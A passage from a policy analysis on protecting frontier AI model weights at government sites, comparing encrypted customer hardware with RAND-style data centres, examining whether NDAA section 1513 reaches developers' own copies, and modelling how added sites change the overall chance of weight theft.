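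Government agencies could meet some of the requirements more easily than the developers for whom the task force wrote them. A classified site already has an outside accreditor and government-vetted staff. A developer would have its own security chief certify the building, and the draft questions how much assurance this provides. The draft acknowledges contributions from security leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic but states that being listed does not imply endorsement. No developer or agency appears to have announced that it meets the standard.

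### What is in use, and what it would leave exposed

Encrypting weights on customer hardware is the protection closest to real use at government sites. Google has government customers for Gemini on its air-gapped cloud, and the product supports confidential computing. Public information doesn't show whether a particular agency has switched on this protection, or whether it keeps the weights from the agency's own administrators as well as protecting the agency's data. No government has announced a data centre built to RAND's design.

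The table compares how the two approaches would respond to particular attacks if their operators implemented them well.

| Attack | Encrypted weights on customer hardware | Data centre on RAND's lines |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals the delivery drive | The file is useless without the key, but the thief can keep it and wait | The same, provided that the developer encrypts the drive |
| An administrator copies the stored weights | The copy stays encrypted | Few people can reach the storage, and the outgoing link is too slow for the file |
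| Someone opens a running server | Attacks like TEE.fail may expose the weights or the keys | Guards and restricted entry are the main defence |
| A supplier hides a flaw in a chip | The flaw may let an attacker read the enclave | The flaw may give an attacker the inference zone, but not a fast way out |
| A user collects answers to train an imitation | No protection | The limited rate slows the user down |

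An agency could combine the two approaches by running enclaves inside a data centre of RAND's type. A thief would then need both to defeat the encryption and to get the file out.

Weights on a drive that leaves the building need especially careful encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store encrypted weights until the key leaks or somebody breaks the encryption. A developer can limit the damage by using a different key for each site, so that one leaked key does not unlock every stored copy. Models also lose value as they age, so the longer a thief has to wait, the less the weights are worth.

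Neither approach could reliably keep weights from a government that decided to take them. A state that owned a RAND-style centre would command the guards, and could open the machines or remove the limit on outgoing data. The design can help the government keep out foreign spies, but only while the government wants to follow the rules. If a developer doubts that the government will follow them, it would be safer to offer remote access or install a model whose weights the developer could tolerate losing.

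## Whether hardening reaches the developer's own copy, and the arithmetic of total risk

Encrypted hardware and data centres like RAND's protect only the government's copy of the weights. To offset the risk that new copies add, government work would also have to make the developer's own copy safer. A US law passed in December 2025 could have this effect. It directs the Pentagon to set security requirements for its AI suppliers and lists model weights among the things to protect.

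### What section 1513 requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defence policy law, was enacted for fiscal year 2026 on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of physical security and cybersecurity practices for AI (AGORA database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The Secretary must then make contractors follow it by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's contracting rules, or by similar action. The lawyers Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) called this "an important first" and expect the framework to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the programme that checks how well defence contractors protect government information.

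The framework must address theft, tampering, insiders and supply chains. Its requirements get stricter as the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy increases, so it takes account of the model itself, unlike accreditation for classified data. For the AI systems attackers most want, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that covers government computers used for intelligence, military command or classified information. To guard its core weights this well, a developer would need some of the measures RAND places at SL4 and SL5.

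The act also gives the Pentagon grounds to require less of contractors. The Pentagon must tailor the requirements narrowly to what each contractor does, and weigh the security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development. Where feasible, it should write any extra requirements to cover all of its software, with specific provisions for highly capable AI if needed.

### Which copies the law covers

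Whether section 1513 reaches the core weights depends on two definitions. It covers any AI system the Department acquires, plus "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle", such as source code, training data and weights. It binds companies that develop, deploy, store or host such technology under an agreement with the Pentagon.

On a broad reading, this includes the developer's own systems. The developer's copy of a model contains the same weights as the Pentagon's copy, and the machines that trained the model are part of its development. But a narrower reading is also plausible, because the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* discusses the section in terms of those risks, after describing experts' warnings that commercial AI gives adversaries more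 ways to undermine military systems. If a spy stole the weights from the developer, the Pentagon's copy would keep working. A company that sold the Pentagon a finished commercial model could also argue that it had developed nothing under the contract.

The table applies the definitions to different copies. The Pentagon has not published its own interpretation, so most of the answers are uncertain.

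| Copy | Does section 1513 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A model installed on a Pentagon network | Yes |
| The developer's copy of a variant it trained under a Pentagon agreement | Probably |
| The developer's copy of a commercial model that the Pentagon also uses | Unclear; the definition of the technology is broad, but the requirements must be narrowly tailored |
| Copies of the same model that serve the public from commercial clouds | Unclear; the cloud company may have no Pentagon agreement that concerns them |
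| A model the developer has not yet released | Probably not, unless the Pentagon acquires it |
| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | Probably not, because the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department |
| A copy on a foreign government's premises | Probably not |

The likely gap for unreleased models matters most, because their weights are often a developer's most valuable. Developers that sell through another company, such as Palantir or Amazon, may also fall outside the law, because their agreement is with that company rather than the Pentagon. The Pentagon could close this second gap by making its main contractors pass the requirements on to their suppliers, as it already does with some other cybersecurity duties.

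CMMC applies to the systems that hold government information, so many contractors limit their costs by putting that information on a separate network and having only that network certified. An AI developer could likewise build a secure environment for its Pentagon work and leave its main training systems as they are. To prevent this, the Pentagon would have to write the rule to cover the weights wherever they are. CMMC also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, and if the Pentagon carried this exemption over to its rule for AI developers, they might claim it for models they sell unchanged to the public.

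Two other sections of the act deal with AI security, but neither clearly binds developers. Section 1512 calls for a security policy on AI used within the Department, covering risks such as unauthorised access and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) (Congressional Research Service (2026)). According to Lawfare, section 6601 directs the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states. This guidance directly addresses the threat to core weights, and a developer could use it to better protect all its systems, but following it is voluntary.

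### Its status, and the bills that could follow it

The act sets no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. In *The NDAA*, the lawyers Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) still treated the framework as work in progress that July, and no finished framework or amended contract rule appears to have been made public since. The lawyers contrasted the section's call to weigh costs and benefits with Hegseth's January memorandum, which declared that "speed wins". They took the memorandum as a sign of how the Department would weigh them and thought Congress might have to keep checking.

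Congress may soon add to the pressure for speed. In May 2026, a subcommittee's text for the next year's act, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, proposed a framework for putting AI systems on the Department's main AI platforms, at several classification levels, within 30 days of public release. This would write the goal in Hegseth's memorandum into law. The text would also require the Department to follow the security framework from the earlier section 1513 and to keep a registry of each system's versions and security status, which could help officials find old copies that need deleting. The bill has its own section 1513, which concerns autonomous weapons and does not replace the earlier one.

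The House passed its version of the act on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text in late November, so the proposed 30-day framework may change or disappear. The Senate committee's version would standardise how the military services approve their systems and set up a Department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. These measures also concern what happens inside the Department.

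A separate bill could cover theft from the developer's own machines. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, defines a covered contractor as one that develops or provides a frontier model to the Department. Its list of covered incidents begins with the theft of model weights, including credible evidence of attempts, and the definition does not say that the weights must be on a government system. The House subcommittee's proposed incident programme, by contrast, covers AI systems within the Department, and its definition of an incident does not mention theft. The Senate referred Gillibrand's bill to its armed services committee the day she introduced it.

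Knowing about thefts and attempted thefts would help even without stricter rules. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. Most AI companies have no duty to report such incidents, so neither the government nor outside researchers can tell how often attackers get close to the weights.

### Gaps in the standards the Pentagon would use

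Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build on existing standards as far as it can, particularly NIST's 800 series and CMMC. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) assessed how well several of these standards fit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. They included NIST's general catalogue (SP 800-53) and the standard on which CMMC draws most heavily (SP 800-171). The paper found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, but that none was designed for AI training.

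Ordinary security tools inspect traffic entering and leaving a building or network. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange so much data so quickly that many monitoring tools can't inspect it, and the connections between the chips lack the points where a tool would normally be placed. An attacker who got into the cluster might therefore move through it unseen. The Foundation also warns that an attacker who took over the systems that administrators use to manage the machines could spread across the whole cluster.

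Existing standards also do not adequately cover who may read checkpoints or how to detect changes to them. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights that engineers save during training so that they can resume after a failure, and each one is a portable copy of the model. A long training run can produce many checkpoints, so a developer may have to protect numerous copies before any government receives one.

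A framework that only repeated the NIST controls could therefore leave core weights exposed even at a developer that complied fully. The act allows the Pentagon to go further by extending existing standards and adding parts for highly capable AI. The Foundation recommends a similar approach, starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding protections for weights, checkpoints and management networks. Its analysis does not cover inference, so the Pentagon would need other work for the copies that answer users' requests.

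Timing affects how much a new standard can achieve. IAPS points out that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that companies are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate. If the contract rules arrive after the current wave of construction, developers will have to choose between rebuilding expensive sites and asking for exemptions.

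### What developers have shown so far

ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* argues that procurement requirements give suppliers a market incentive to guard against model theft. This is a prediction, because ARI wrote before the requirements existed, and ARI is an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513. According to IAPS, a company will probably spend too little on preventing a breach, because some of the harm falls on national security and the company's competitors. A contract could make up some of the shortfall.

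The Pentagon's bargaining power is limited, though. Anthropic risked its place on classified networks to keep two restrictions on how the military used Claude. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere might also refuse a security rule that slowed all its research. The Pentagon wants the newest models within weeks and would find it hard to reject a leading one over the developer's weak security.

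No developer appears to have said publicly that government work changed how it protects its core weights. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance comes fairly close to showing such a change, because US rules require a cleared company to have a programme for detecting insider threats. But that programme exists to protect classified information, and a researcher who handles commercial weights may never see any. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets security standards according to what its models can do, whoever the customers are.

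OpenAI is a better example because its FedRAMP approval covers versions of ChatGPT and its API that the company runs with its cloud suppliers, so federal requirements apply to some machines that OpenAI itself uses to serve models. The approval is meant to protect agencies' data and is at the Moderate level, below the High baseline that RAND includes in SL4. The example also suggests that government requirements reach a developer most directly when agencies use its remote service, which needs no government copy of the model.

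If a developer's core security improved, outsiders would struggle to tell why, because competitors, investors and more dangerous models also give developers reasons to protect their weights. A developer could show that government work was the cause by publishing which controls it adopted for a contract and whether it then applied them to its training and commercial systems.

### Adding up the chances of theft

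A simple calculation shows how much hardening it would take to make up for government copies. Let p₀ be the chance that someone steals a model from the developer or its commercial hosts in a given year, and let p₁ to pₙ be the chances at n government sites. If the thefts are independent, the chance that every copy stays safe is the product of the separate chances of safety. The chance of at least one theft, P, is therefore:

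P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) … (1 − pₙ)

The numbers here are invented, because nobody has published reliable estimates for particular sites. Suppose the developer's copy has a 10% chance of being stolen each year, and the developer adds one government site with a 3% chance. The chance that both copies stay safe is 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873, so P, the chance that at least one is stolen, is 12.7%. The site adds 2.7 percentage points rather than 3 because in some years both copies would be stolen.

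To find the break-even point, let S be the chance of a theft from at least one government site. The developer has to reduce its own chance from p₀ to:

(p₀ − S) / (1 − S)

With one site at 3%, the developer's own risk would have to fall from 10% to 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7.2%, to bring the total back to 10%. Government work would therefore have to remove more than a quarter of the developer's risk. If S is greater than p₀, the government sites alone are riskier than the developer was at the start, and even perfect protection of the developer's copy could not bring the total back to p₀.

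| Government sites | Chance at each site | Chance at any site (S) | Total if the developer stays at 10% | Developer's chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 3% | 8.7% | 17.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 3% | 14.1% | 22.7% | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.5% | 3.0% | 12.7% | 7.3% |

The last row assumes six installations, the number per supplier in the illustrative count for the Pentagon. Six sites that each have a 0.5% chance of theft add about as much risk as one site with a 3% chance. A developer could therefore supply several well-guarded sites for the same added risk as one mediocre site, but it would need good evidence that the sites were that secure.

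### Flaws that several sites share

The formula assumes that a theft at one site doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. But the developer and its hosts may use the same AI chips, cloud company and software for running the model. An attacker who finds a flaw in one of these could use it at several sites.

Whether or not the risks at different sites are related, P is at least the largest single chance and at most the sum of all the chances. For a developer at 10% and one site at 3%, P is between 10% and 13%. With five such sites, it is between 10% and 25%. The table assumes independence, which gives results near the top of both ranges, so it overstates the added risk if sites mostly fail together.

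Suppose a shared flaw has a 2% chance each year of exposing both the developer's copy and one government copy, and that the developer's 10% risk and the government site's 3% risk already include this. If all other causes are independent, P is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97) / 0.98, or 10.9%. The government site adds only 0.9 percentage points, instead of the 2.7 it would add if the two risks were fully independent, because most thefts from it would happen in years when the developer's own copy was stolen too.

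A shared flaw still harms security, because it may raise each site's chance of theft. Using different products at each site would keep one flaw from exposing every site, but would give attackers more products to search for flaws. A service can keep running on a backup if one site fails, but attackers need only one successful theft to get the model weights. Developers may therefore do better to choose one well-tested design for every site and fix its flaws quickly.

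The sites may also affect each other's risk directly. If an attacker at the government site found passwords or software that helped with an attack on the developer, the new copy would raise p₀. A connection for updates or monitoring could also help an attacker at either site reach the other. To include these effects in the formula, someone would have to re-estimate p₀ after the site is connected.

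### Attackers who choose the easiest target

If there is only one thief, who knows how secure every site is and attacks only the easiest, P equals the largest chance of theft at any single site. If the developer's chance is 10%, adding one government site at 3%, or five of them, leaves P at 10%. Hardening the developer's copy lowers P until the developer's chance falls to 3%. After that, the thief would attack a government site instead, and further hardening of the developer's copy would not lower P.

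This gives a much more favourable result than the table, but it assumes a single, very well-informed attacker. Real attackers have different opportunities. One state might have a 10% chance of stealing the weights from the developer, while another has recruited an administrator at the government's host, which gives it a 3% chance there but only 1% against the developer. Without a government copy, the total chance of theft is 1 − 0.90 × 0.99, or 10.9%. With one, the second state targets the government's copy instead, because its access is more useful there, and the total rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.97, or 12.7%.

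Most real cases probably fall between these models. Criminal groups have little reason to start with a classified network, whereas foreign intelligence services already target such networks for their documents. The same government site may therefore add almost nothing to the risk from criminals but noticeably more to the risk from a leading state.

### Why the developer's starting point matters

If thefts are independent, a new government site with a theft risk of S adds (1 − p₀) × S to the total risk, where p₀ is the risk of theft from the developer. The worse the developer's own security is, the less the site adds. If p₀ is 60%, one site at 3% raises the total to 61.2%, and the developer could offset the increase by reducing p₀ to 58.8%. Five such sites would raise the total only to 65.7%, which the developer could offset by reducing p₀ to 53.4%.

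At the other extreme, suppose a developer has reached something like SL5 and its yearly chance of theft is 1%. Adding one site at 3% brings the total to about 4%, and even if hardening cut the risk to the developer's own copy to zero, the total would still be 3%. Extra copies are therefore a minor concern for a poorly protected developer but potentially the main concern for a very secure one. If developers do reach SL5, a government installation that adds little risk now could become the weakest point even if nothing at the site changes.

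Commercial copies make the break-even point harder to reach if government work hardens only the developer's own systems. OpenAI's models may already run with as many as six outside cloud companies, so p₀ combines the chances of theft at many places. Suppose half of the developer's 10% comes from its own systems, at 5%, and the rest from its commercial hosts, at about 5.3%. To make up for one government site at 3%, hardening only the developer's own systems would have to cut their chance from 5% to about 2.1%. That is a reduction of nearly 60%, compared with 28% if the hardening reached the commercial hosts too. Even if the developer's own systems were perfectly protected, the total chance of theft would still be 8.1%.

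If six commercial hosts accounted equally for the whole 10% risk, each would have about a 1.7% chance of theft. A government site with the same chance would add about 1.6 percentage points to the total, as would a seventh commercial host. Anyone who objects to the government site because of weight theft should therefore object equally to the seventh commercial host, unless the government site is less secure or attracts more capable attackers.

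The formula also treats every theft as equally harmful, though a thief gains less from an old model. Suppose the government site's model is worth only 40% as much to a thief as the developer's newest one, and worth nothing extra to a thief who already has the newest. The developer could then break even on the value at risk by cutting its own chance of theft to 8.9% instead of 7.2%. Installing models within 30 days of release, as the Pentagon aims to do, would push that figure back towards 7.2%. A copy trained on classified data could be worth more to a foreign service than the developer's newest model, in which case the developer would need to harden its systems further.

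### The deployments compared

The deployments differ in where the weights are stored, who runs the machines, how updates arrive and what a thief would gain.

| Deployment | Where the weights sit | Who runs the machines | How updates arrive | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Gov | Azure cloud regions that many agencies share | Microsoft | Microsoft adds new models to its regions | The same models as the public service, often older |
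| Claude Gov | Amazon's classified cloud, and perhaps a contractor's systems | Amazon, perhaps also Palantir | Anthropic delivers a complete new model, which the hosts and the Pentagon test | A variant that Anthropic does not sell to the public |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | A supercomputer on a classified network | The laboratory's contractor | By courier; no later delivery is publicly known | An old model that OpenAI has since surpassed |
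| The Pentagon's 2026 agreements | Secret and higher networks, at an undisclosed number of sites | Mostly undisclosed; several cloud companies have agreements | Largely undisclosed; the goal is within 30 days of release | Recent models from several developers |
| Gemini, connected | A server on the customer's premises | The customer maintains the hardware and Google the software | Google manages the software remotely | A version of Flash, the faster and cheaper line, in encrypted form |
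| Gemini, air-gapped | A site belonging to the customer or a contractor | The customer or contractor | On a portable drive for the platform software, and presumably for models | Flash or Pro weights, which confidential computing may protect |

The deployments would change different numbers in the formula. Another agency on ChatGPT Gov does not increase n, because it uses weights that Microsoft already holds. Claude Gov and the Los Alamos installation each added at least one site. The Pentagon's plan could add many sites and would keep their models recent. Google's encryption lowers the chance of theft at a customer's site, though by less if the customer's own government is the likely thief.

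Far fewer of the deployments could lower p₀, the chance that the developer's own copy is stolen. The Pentagon's agreements might eventually do so if section 1513 leads to rules that cover the developers' own systems. Google's agreements with foreign governments would need their own security terms to have that effect.
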